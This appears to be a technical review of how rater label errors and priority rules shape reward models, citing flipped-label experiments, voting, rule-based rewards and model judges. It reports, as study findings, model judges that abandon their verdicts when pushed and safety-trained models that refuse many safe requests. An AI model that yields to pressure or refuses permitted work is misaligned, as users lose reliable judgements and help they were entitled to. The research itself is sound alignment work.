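Large reward gaps shrink most because random flips limit how often any answer can win. If 10% of labels flip, no answer can win more than 90% of the time, so no gap can exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. A strict priority rule should produce very large gaps, because raters who follow it choose the same answer on every conflict pair. Random error therefore removes much of the difference between a strict rule and a mild preference.

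This assumes plenty of labels, but conflict pairs may be scarce. With only a few labels, the wrong answer can come out ahead by chance. If raters make errors at rate e, a developer needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels to order two nearly equal answers with the same confidence as with error-free labels. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% error and four times as many at 25%.

The formula also assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the chance of a wrong label in preference data depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. If so, the formula applies to each kind of pair separately. Raters might err on 10% of all pairs but on 60% of those where the more helpful answer contains a subtle falsehood. The reward model would then learn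 the correct order in general but the reverse order for subtle falsehoods, which is a systematic error despite the low overall error rate.

### When scores add up

Random error may cause priority violations even if it preserves the order of every pair. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, and it does this by extending what it learned from the training pairs.

As a simple model, suppose an answer's score is the sum of what its qualities are worth. Each point of helpfulness is worth 0.5, and being safe is worth some amount S. In every conflict pair in the training data, the unsafe answer is 2 points more helpful, which gives it an advantage of 1. If raters choose the safe answer 75% of the time, the fitted scores must satisfy

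S − 1 = ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.10, so S ≈ 2.10.

This reward model scores the safe answer higher on every conflict pair in training, although a quarter of the labels broke the rule. But if the unsafe answer in a new pair is 5 points more helpful, helpfulness contributes 2.5, which is more than the S of 2.10. The model then scores the unsafe answer higher and predicts a 60% chance that it wins. If raters had chosen the safe answer 90% of the time in training, S would be 3.20, and the safe answer would have a 67% chance of winning.

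| How often raters chose the safe answer | Value of safety (S) | Helpfulness advantage that safety can outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.10 | 4.2 points |
| 84% | 2.66 | 5.3 points |
| 90% | 3.20 | 6.4 points |
| 99% | 5.60 | 11.2 points |

On a seven-point scale, answers can differ by at most 6 points. For safety to win every time in this example, raters need to follow the rule on at least 88% of conflict pairs. The 84% in the second row, which is the optimistic estimate of compliance corresponding to 73% agreement between raters, is slightly too low.

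A reward model's violation rate can be higher or lower than its raters'. If raters follow the rule 75% of the time, and the unsafe answer in the test pairs is more helpful by 1 to 6 whole points, with each gap equally common, the reward model breaks the rule on two of the six gaps. That is 33% of pairs, compared with 25% for the raters. If the test includes only gaps of up to 4 points, the same reward model never breaks the rule.

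It is hard to say whether the labels or the reward model caused the violations at 5 and 6 points. Perfect labels would have prevented them, because training would have kept raising the value of safety. A reward model that had learned "safe always beats unsafe" would also have prevented them. But the training pairs were all 2 points apart, so they contained no evidence about how raters would judge a larger gap.

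Random labeling errors can tilt a reward model toward helpfulness even if they affect all pairs equally, because they shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose that without errors, safety would add 5 to an answer's score and each point of helpfulness would add 0.5, so safety could outweigh a helpfulness advantage of up to 10 points. The training data contain conflict pairs like those above, with a score gap of 4, and ordinary pairs whose answers differ by one point of helpfulness, with a gap of 0.5. If 10% of all labels are flipped, the fitted gaps become 2.05 and 0.40. The fitted value of safety drops to about 2.8, which can outweigh only about 7 points of helpfulness. With 25% of labels flipped, safety can outweigh only about 6.

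Real reward models are more complicated than a sum of two terms, but Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimated similar values for one in *SEAL*. They studied a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant before and after training on Anthropic's data. GPT-4 Turbo marked the features of each text, and the researchers fitted an additive formula to the reward model's scores. Before the training, harmless text scored 0.85 points *lower* than harmful text, other features being equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher, while the value of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The researchers assumed that the values add up, so the results don't prove that they do. But they suggest that labels can change the value a reward model places on safety by almost three points, and that this value remains finite.

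The standard training method also doesn't use how strongly raters felt. In the example above, S depended only on how often raters chose the safe answer, so "significantly better" counted the same as "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe several attempts to use this information. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences, and Nvidia multiplied the loss by up to three for HelpSteer2. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers chose these numbers by intuition, and propose learning the boundaries between the levels from the data. Such methods could make safety worth more if raters call the safe answer "significantly better" whenever a priority rule decides the pair, but they won't help if raters are equally emphatic when they break the rule.

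### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in some of the pairs in Anthropic's data, then training reward models on it. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

Flipping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With 30% flipped, the small model still chose the labelled winner more than 61% of the time. Score gaps were more sensitive to label errors than accuracy was. The small model's average gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were wrong. This broadly fits the formula, in which small gaps halve when 25% of labels are wrong and large gaps halve at a lower error rate.

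A reward model's preferences can change on many pairs while its accuracy barely falls. With 10% of labels flipped, the model's preference changed on 11% of pairs. Since accuracy fell by less than a point, about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Retraining alone may have caused some of these changes. But if many of that 6% were conflict pairs, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice.

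Noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, when the labels contain no information about quality. Longer answers often look more helpful, so this is another way undirected errors might favour helpfulness, although Wu did not test conflict pairs separately.

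Label errors did the most damage on close calls. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned and changed the small model's preference on 40% of pairs. Flipping the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact and changed the small model's preference on 23%. This is surprising because the training loss penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Wu argues that close calls supply a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

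Flipping every pair of one kind is a systematic error. If conflict pairs are close calls for raters, even a small share of wrong labels overall could be a serious problem when they are concentrated on those pairs. But pairs can also be close because the two answers are almost the same, and Wu did not report how many involved a conflict.

The experiment treats Anthropic's original labels as correct, even though the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only 63% of comparisons. Any priority violation in those labels therefore counts as a right answer. Wu's test of practical consequences also treats the original labels as correct. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 answers, a reward model trained on flipped labels picked the best, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded the pick. With half the labels flipped, the picks were no better than random,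 yet the scores from the reward model that made them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look unlikely given a model's predictions, to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. Their estimates were 39% for Anthropic's data, 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Anthropic's dataset has 160,800 pairs, and Pan and colleagues list exactly twice as many samples, so they seem to have labelled each answer separately as good or bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then count as an error, so the 39% should not be read as the share of comparisons that raters got wrong.

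The low figures are not very reassuring either, because Cleanlab is best at finding random errors. If raters share a habit, such as preferring confident answers, the resulting labels are easy to predict, and Cleanlab is unlikely to flag them.

Pan and colleagues also flipped labels in three datasets and tested a method for reducing the effect, which can exclude labels that don't fit those of similar answers. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model's average squared error on unaltered test labels fell from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057. A version that changed the training objective but kept all the labels reached 0.072, so excluding suspect labels accounts for only about half of the improvement. The better reward model also produced a slightly safer language model, whose safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on one test and from 0.217 to 0.268 on another.

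This sort of repair could backfire on a priority rule. If most raters miss the mistakes in confident answers, the few labels that correctly penalize those mistakes won't fit the rest, and the method may discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if the wrong labels follow a consistent pattern.

### Do reward models repeat the raters' choices?

Buyl and colleagues compared raters with reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness data and PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted how often each went against the principles on pairs where the principles did not conflict. For each dataset, they trained two reward models themselves and also used the most downloaded one for that dataset.

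| Who or what chose | Anthropic's data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model based on Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% |

The dataset where raters went against the principles more often also produced the worse reward models, which suggests that the models may have learned this from the raters. But the raters and the models could have gone against the principles on different pairs, and Buyl and colleagues don't report the overlap. On Anthropic's data, the overlap between the raters and the Llama-based reward model could be anywhere from 0% to 21.8% of the pairs. It would be about 6% if their choices were unrelated.

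The two groups might also resemble each other because some pairs are hard for both, or because GPT-4o, which decided what the principles favoured, made mistakes. If GPT-4o misjudges a pair, a rater and a reward model that choose correctly will both count as wrong.

The figures are some evidence that random slips by the raters don't fully explain the reward models' violations. If the raters' 28.9% were all random slips, a reward model with enough data should have averaged them out and seldom violated the principles. The reward models' rates were only modestly lower, between 21% and 23%. The remaining violations must come from systematic error, from poor learning or from GPT-4o.

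The measure leaves out pairs on which principles conflict, so none of these percentages is a rate of priority violation. Buyl and colleagues mention departures from a predefined hierarchy of principles only to say that these are outside the scope of their work.

Their comparison of how raters and reward models rank the principles addresses the question more directly, because it uses response pairs on which principles conflict. The two reward models they trained put 14% and 21% of the principle pairs in a different order from Anthropic's raters, and about 16% in a different order from the PKU-SafeRLHF raters. The most downloaded reward models, which also learned from other datasets, differed on more of the principle pairs, 28% and 36%. One would expect this if reward models learn priorities from their labels. However, the standard errors are between 4 and 6 percentage points, and the downloaded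 models also differ in ways other than their training data.

A language model may not learn what its reward model learned. Buyl and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama 3 and Mistral, then asked each language model which of two answers was better. Training barely changed how often the language models' choices went against the principles. On Anthropic's data, Llama's rate rose from 66.1% to 67.3%. But how a model judges finished answers may not reliably predict what it writes.

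### Labels that reward models don't learn

To check how well InstructGPT's reward model generalized, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups (±0.4 points) and 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group (±0.9 points).

The small difference suggests that the reward models learned mostly what the raters had in common. But all the raters had been told to put helpfulness first, so a reward model could predict new raters' judgments very well and still break a truthfulness-first rule whenever helpfulness and truthfulness conflict.

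It is less clear how much the reward models failed to learn. Raters disagree with one another, so even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is compatible with very different limits on how accurately a reward model could predict their choices.

- If 84% of raters would choose the same answer on every pair, a perfect reward model would be right 84% of the time.
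- If all raters agree on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, a perfect reward model would be right only 72.6% of the time.

Given these two extremes, a reward model with 72.4% accuracy could be anywhere from 11 points below the highest accuracy these labels allow to almost at it, assuming that OpenAI measured agreement and accuracy on similar comparisons. Much of any priority violation could come from the reward model itself if it is 11 points below, but if it is almost at the maximum, it has very little left to learn from these labels.

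Revel and colleagues examined individual pairs and found that the OpenAssistant reward model agreed with the raters' labels on 74% of them after training on Anthropic's data, up from 57%. The other 26% consisted of 18% where the model disagreed with the labels both before and after training, and 8% where it disagreed only after training.

The researchers compared the raters' labels with GPT-4 Turbo's judgements to find out whether the labels or the reward model were wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labels on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both times. Many of the labels that the reward model never learned may therefore have been mistakes.

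The published rates give a rough split of all the pairs, assuming that pairs with no clear verdict from GPT-4 Turbo resemble the rest.

| | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the rater | GPT-4 Turbo disagrees with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model agrees with the rater | 61% | 13% |
| Reward model disagrees with the rater | 10% | 16% |

If GPT-4 Turbo were always right, the reward model would be wrong on 23% of the pairs. It would have agreed with a mistaken rater on 13% and disagreed with a correct one on 10%, so a little over half of its mistakes would match a mistake in the labels. But on about half of the 13%, the reward model already agreed with the rater before it was trained on Anthropic's data, so the labels may not have caused those mistakes.

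The split is also a weak guide to priority violations. GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of the pairs, so the table depends on the remaining 27%. It's also unclear how the researchers combined its judgements when helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. They say they put helpfulness first, but in their example a less helpful, less harmful answer wins. On conflict pairs, these two readings lead to opposite conclusions about who was wrong.

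Revel and colleagues also found signs that the reward model responded to style. They had another language model rewrite the answers in 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and analysed pairs where GPT-4 Turbo's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness did not change. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell by three points, and the odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive in tone. A reward model whose ranking of two answers changes because of tone has failed to learn what makes an answer harmless. But it may have learned to favour a positive tone from raters who liked cheerful answers, so this failure could also come from the labels.

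### Relabelling and retraining

To measure the labels' share, researchers could take the conflict pairs in a training set, relabel them correctly under the priority rule, and train the reward model again with everything else unchanged. If the reward model breaks the rule on a fraction V₀ of new conflict pairs with the original labels and V₁ with the corrected ones, the labels' share of the violations is

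(V₀ − V₁) / V₀.

Adding steps in between would separate the sources. The violation rates in the following table are invented.

| Labels used for training | Violations by the reward model | What the drop measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, from a helpfulness-first instruction | 40% | |
| One rater per pair, harmlessness-first instruction | 25% | Different instructions (15 points) |
| Majority of five raters, same instruction | 20% | Random error (5 points) |
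| Specialists check each pair and agree on a verdict | 8% | Systematic error (12 points) |

In this example, the labels account for 32 of the 40 points, or 80%, and the remaining 8 points come from the reward model itself.

The steps would not separate the sources perfectly. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, so a little random error would remain in the third row and count as systematic in the fourth. The result would also depend on the order of the steps, since the sources interact. The researchers would have to repeat each training run several times, because chance differences between runs can change verdicts. Distinguishing 25% from 20% reliably would take about 1,100 test pairs per version, or fewer if the researchers tested every version on the same pairs. Some test pairs should have larger differences in helpfulness than the training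 pairs, since the additive example goes wrong at those larger differences.

No published study appears to have done this with a priority rule. Kumar, Smith and Yadav nearly had the materials to do it, since they filtered two datasets to keep only pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. But they used the filtered data for all their training runs, so their results can't show what the filtering changed.

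The closest result for reward models comes from Movva and colleagues. They relabelled harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, where voters had voted against refusals, and trained on the corrected data. Safety improved by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, with no loss of overall performance. This is good evidence that labels can cause a large part of a reward model's unsafe preferences. But Arena voters had no priority rule to follow, so the result mostly shows the effect of having no instructions, rather than of raters breaking instructions they were given.

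The 37% is an improvement in safety accuracy, not the labels' share of the mistakes. If accuracy started at 50%, a relative improvement of 37% would raise it to 68.5% and remove 37% of the mistakes, while an improvement of 37 percentage points would raise it to 87% and remove 74%. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, so the result applies more to conflicts over safety than to conflicts over truth.

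*SAFER* (2025) describes a way to choose which labels to change. It scores each preference pair by how strongly it reinforces safety in a reward model. Researchers can then flip the labels of the highest-scoring pairs to harm the model deliberately, or discard the lowest-scoring pairs, which should help. They could use the same approach on conflict pairs to measure how many wrong labels it takes before a reward model starts to break the rule.

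A program can also apply the rules. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model identifies the attributes of a prompt and its answers, and a fixed set of rules then determines which answer wins. An automatic check confirms that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. The researchers trained a language model on these labels, then started over and trained it on labels from a language model judge. The design prevents lapses in applying the rules, but the labeling model can still misidentify the attributes. The study doesn't measure the raters' share of the priority violations, because it involves no human preference labels and no separate reward model. The rules also selected the pairs for both runs, so the comparison may not apply to pairs that a judge would have selected.

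The cleanest comparison of old and new human judgements uses a safety classifier, which labels single prompts as safe or harmful, rather than a reward model. For *Paved with True Intents*, six students relabelled difficult prompts and changed more than a quarter of the labels. The researchers then trained the same classifier on the original labels and on the new ones, using the same prompts and training method. The new labels raised F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are actually harmful, from 0.800 to 0.811.

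That is a small gain for so many changed labels, and it may be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for two other classifiers in *Paved with True Intents* extend about 0.012 on either side. The changes moved 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe, so their effects on the classifier may have partly cancelled out. Raters who break a priority rule by choosing the more helpful answer all bias the labels in the same direction, so correcting those labels could make a bigger difference.

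## What makes raters apply a priority rule more consistently?

Companies have tried to make raters more consistent by splitting the question into parts, training the raters, asking several people, and replacing people with models. Each method removes only some kinds of error. A second rater, for example, can catch a careless mistake but not a harm that most raters overlook. No published study seems to have compared the methods on the same set of conflict pairs, so most of the evidence comes from projects that used several at once.

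### Letting software apply the rule

If raters judge helpfulness and safety separately, a program can apply the priority rule to their ratings. The crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* first checked each answer, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers for helpfulness and safety.

A program could combine these labels with a rule such as "if only one answer is safe, choose it; otherwise choose the more helpful one". For the user who wants to lose weight quickly, if a rater marks the week-long fast unsafe and the smaller portions safe, the program chooses the smaller portions, however helpful the rater found the fast. The program makes the same trade-off for every pair. If the company later changes its rule, it can rerun the program with the new rule on the existing labels instead of paying for new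 ones.

If raters score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and a program applies the priority rule, raters no longer have to weigh the two qualities themselves. *Safe RLHF* reports that when its researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ratings but less than 80% of the overall preferences. Some of that gap may reflect how the researchers weighed the qualities rather than mistakes by the crowdworkers. The program can't determine what is harmful, such as whether a fast is dangerous, so raters can still disagree about harm.

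Ratings of different qualities can also influence one another. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One answer explains how to use a go-between, and the other warns against bribery and suggests a lawyer. The rater ranked the second answer higher for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. The rater may have marked down the first answer's helpfulness because it was harmful, although a lawyer may well be more useful to this person.

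Instructions can also mix helpfulness with harmlessness. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, has raters score a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness, partly because it is unhelpful. Among safe replies, the harmlessness score therefore partly measures helpfulness.

When raters judge safety and helpfulness separately, accuracy is still part of the helpfulness rating. The helpfulness guidelines that Ji and colleagues used put accuracy ahead of informativeness and instruction-following. Software can apply the rule that safety outranks helpfulness, but raters still have to apply the rule that accuracy outranks everything else within helpfulness. Removing that task would require a separate rating for accuracy.

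*Safe RLHF* trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the safety labels and rankings, rather than using a program to pick the winner of each pair. A cost above zero means unsafe. The researchers then trained the language model to earn a high average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. The weight on harm rises automatically when the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't.

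The limit applies to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still give some unsafe answers. In the second and third rounds of training, the limit was −3, which would be met by one answer with a cost of −10 and an unsafe one with a cost of +4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *MidPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports one case where a model trained this way was far too cautious about a safe request and another where it gave a harmful answer to an unsafe one.

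Over three rounds, the models' share of harmful answers fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, though the researchers also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from earlier versions. Ji and colleagues trained three language models on separate ratings and three on overall preferences. Those trained on separate ratings beat the original models on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0% of comparisons, compared with 86.1% to 88.6% for those trained on overall preferences. They also did better on helpfulness. But the two groups were also trained with different methods, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

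### Asking about one rule at a time

Raters have much less to decide when asked whether an answer contains a threat than when asked whether it is harmful. DeepMind tested this difference with its chatbot Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and 1,078 conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot break either one specific rule or a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged the conversations against every rule, with two raters per rule.

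To allow a comparison with the general question, the researchers merged the answers about specific harms into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for the merged verdict (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general question (0.29 to 0.46). This is a real improvement, but 0.53 is still low. A rater judged at most five rules per conversation, so a merged verdict probably combined several people's answers, which makes the comparison less exact. Agreement was also low on some specific rules, such as the one against microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias).

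Specific rules can miss harms that nobody thought to list. Of 566 conversations in which people had tried to break the general rule, at least 19 contained a kind of harm that no specific rule covered. A company could keep asking raters the general question as well, and write a new rule whenever it reveals a harm that the specific rules miss.

Raters can answer narrow questions consistently without the combined score putting safety first. In Sparrow's training, Glaese and colleagues rescaled the scores, then added the preference score to the average of the rule scores, which trades rules off against preference at fixed weights instead of ranking them in a strict order. With ten rules, a drop of three units on one rule lowers the total by only 0.3, so a gain of half a unit on preference outweighs it.

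OpenAI enforced the priority order more directly. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid the assumptions raters make when instructions leave gaps. In one experiment, some raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

Their method has three steps.

1. They broke the safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's request". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer.
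2. Written rules turned combinations of statements into a ranking. If the chatbot should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a preachy one, and both rank above an answer with forbidden content.
3. They added a safety score to the ordinary helpfulness score and fitted its weights so that the total reproduced the ranking.

For each pair, the loss in the third step is max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better one). It is zero only if the better answer's total is at least one point higher. If the helpfulness score favours a forbidden answer by 3 points, the safety score has to favour the refusal by at least 4 to bring the loss to zero.

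The table shows how researchers judged the resulting models. The human raters had worked with similar instructions for several months.

| Source of safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules graded by a model | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues emphasize that their rules balanced the two aims better. But if harmlessness strictly comes first, the model trained on human ratings did better, since it produced no forbidden content. That model refused too often, but this doesn't show that its raters misapplied the instructions. An earlier version refused every safe request in the test, and OpenAI traced this to a shortage of examples in which raters had marked down a refusal of a safe request. The data could therefore have been misleading even if every label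 was correct.

Later studies of narrow questions have had mixed results. As described earlier, clinicians who used a form with concrete items agreed well, but HealthBench's physicians often disagreed even when judging a single criterion.

### Screening, training and inspection

Raters who misunderstand the instructions need to be trained or replaced. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a recent study of how language models reason their way towards harmful answers. Raters gave each sentence of a model's reasoning one of 16 labels. The sentence "This activity is illegal" is a "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses, but "performative safety" if it helps anyway.

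Twelve candidates took a test focused on easily confused labels, and the eight who scored above 60% became the raters. One group of four labeled 359 sentences and the other labeled 332. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in the first group and 0.80 in the second, before the raters and researchers discussed their disagreements and settled the final labels by majority vote.

These are high figures for 16 categories, but finding the definition that fits a sentence is easier than deciding whether a large gain in helpfulness justifies a small risk. The researchers also seem to have developed their categories on the same material, since they describe reviewing 691 sentences from 13 pieces of reasoning, which are exactly the totals for the two groups. Agreement on new material could therefore be lower. The study also had no group of unscreened raters, so we can't tell how much the test contributed.

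Sparrow's raters had more preparation, and their task was closer to applying a priority rule. They practised on 5 to 10 examples, saw the correct answer and an explanation after each, and had to pass at least 75% of later comprehension checks. When they chose the best of three replies, they still agreed only 67% of the time, with an alpha of 0.44. Raters who have been taught what a rule means can still differ in which reply they like, and training can't remove that difference.

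Raters can't know every fact, so Glaese and colleagues displayed an extract from a web search beside many of Sparrow's replies to let raters check claims without doing their own research. This should help hurried raters catch errors they would otherwise overlook, although the researchers did not measure how many more they caught. The extract may also be wrong, and Sparrow generated the search queries. Ji and colleagues took the simpler precaution of letting raters withdraw questions beyond their knowledge, such as those that required expertise in finance or physics, but this works only if raters recognize when they lack the knowledge.

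Inspecting labels can catch misunderstandings that remain after training. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, GPT-4 checked 20% of each batch and sent the batch back if fewer than 80% of the labels passed. A human team then checked 10% and required at least 85%, and researchers checked another 5% to 10% to a similar standard.

If the inspectors choose items at random, these checks have the same weakness as OpenAI's screening test. When conflict pairs are rare, a batch can pass even if the raters broke the rule on every one. Inspecting only conflict pairs would expose the problem. With separate ratings, a program can easily find the pairs where one answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the other for safety.

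### What a majority vote can fix

Having several people rate each pair reduces random error. If each rater independently follows the rule with probability p, a majority of three follows it with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p is 75%, that probability is 84%, and it rises to 90% for a majority of five.

Voting lowers compliance if most raters make the same mistake. If a confidently stated falsehood lowers each rater's compliance to 45%, a majority of three follows the rule only 43% of the time. Real projects will have some pairs where voting helps and some where it hurts. In the last row of the table, raters follow the rule 88% of the time on 70% of the conflict pairs and 45% of the time on the rest, which also averages 75%.

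| Conflict pairs | One rater | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Very large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% compliance on every pair | 75% | 84% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 45% compliance on every pair | 45% | 43% | 41% | nearly 0% |
| A mixture of 88% and 45% | 75% | 80% | 81% | about 70% |

When some pairs are easy and others are misleading, adding a few raters helps a little, but a very large group does worse than a single rater. The large group gets the easy pairs right but almost always gets the misleading ones wrong.

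In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority judgment of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula predicts 81% if raters err independently and equally often on every comparison. The raters therefore probably shared some errors, although the researchers' own inconsistency could also explain the shortfall.

Majority voting is particularly likely to miss harms that are hard to notice. If each rater notices a harm 40% of the time, a majority of five raters will notice it only 32% of the time, but at least one of them will notice it 92% of the time. A company could therefore send every answer with at least one flag to a specialist, though this would include some safe answers. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, about 23% of safe answers would be sent to the specialist.

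Oesterling and colleagues similarly suggest adding rules inferred from the labels of groups whose objections a majority would outvote to the majority's rules. An answer would then count as unsafe if either set applies. This protects minority views of harm, but it can only make the standard stricter, which would produce more refusals under a harmlessness-first rule.

Assigning extra raters only to the difficult pairs limits the added work. If 17% of comparisons are conflict pairs, adding four raters to each of those increases the number of judgements by 68%, compared with 400% for adding four raters to every comparison.

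### Replacing people with models

A language model doesn't get tired or forget the guidelines, and it can judge thousands of pairs cheaply, but different models don't always give the same verdicts. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and three from the Qwen family, label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers. The researchers cite earlier work that found more disagreement among people on such tasks. All five models are old by late-2026 standards, and the datasets came without detailed guidelines, so better models with a written rule might agree more.

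*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual models were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. The models agreed more about things a reader can point to in the answer, such as whether it refused a violent request. Human raters show much the same pattern.

Models can come fairly close to experts on narrow questions. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model and three legal experts checked answers against detailed lists of criteria, and the model agreed with each expert on 79.4% of items on average (kappa 0.59). Mu and colleagues found that accuracy on their yes-or-no statements rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. The 94% may be too high, because they had adjusted the model's instructions using the same 518 answers. Even for the largest model, if a ranking depends on four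 such statements and the errors are independent, all four are right only 77% of the time.

When people work alongside a model, their agreement with it is hard to interpret. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more than the crowdworkers did (83.8%). The crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time, but they had seen its recommended labels before deciding, so the two sets of judgements were not independent. Kakkar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the rest of their data and report that each label was about as common as in the human sample, but similar frequencies don't show that the model and the human raters would give the same sentences the same labels.

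Models often change their verdicts when someone pushes them to. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but pushed the models to change it, they did so in a median of 91% of cases. Arguing with a model rater therefore reveals little about whether its first verdict followed the rule. Asking again in a new conversation, with the answers in the opposite order, is a better test. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) combines such swaps with different instructions, including one under which any material factual error is a reason to reject an answer.

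Repeating the question still can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If every copy of a model favors confident falsehoods, a vote among five is no better than one copy's answer. Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ.

The test closest to priority rules is TradeoffBench, from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026). It uses simple tasks, such as arithmetic, where a program can check whether each answer is correct, complete, concise and in the right format, and whether it uses a required word. If each of two answers wins on some criteria and the instructions don't rank the criteria, a model rater should decline to name a winner. Some versions of the test have a separate verdict for this case, while others offer only a tie, which also covers equally good answers.

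TradeoffBench also separates misreading an answer from misapplying a rule. In one condition the model reads both answers, and in another it receives only the verified result for each criterion. A model that goes wrong in the second condition can't have overlooked an error in the text. The same design would work with human raters, who could be told which answer is false before they judge a conflict pair.
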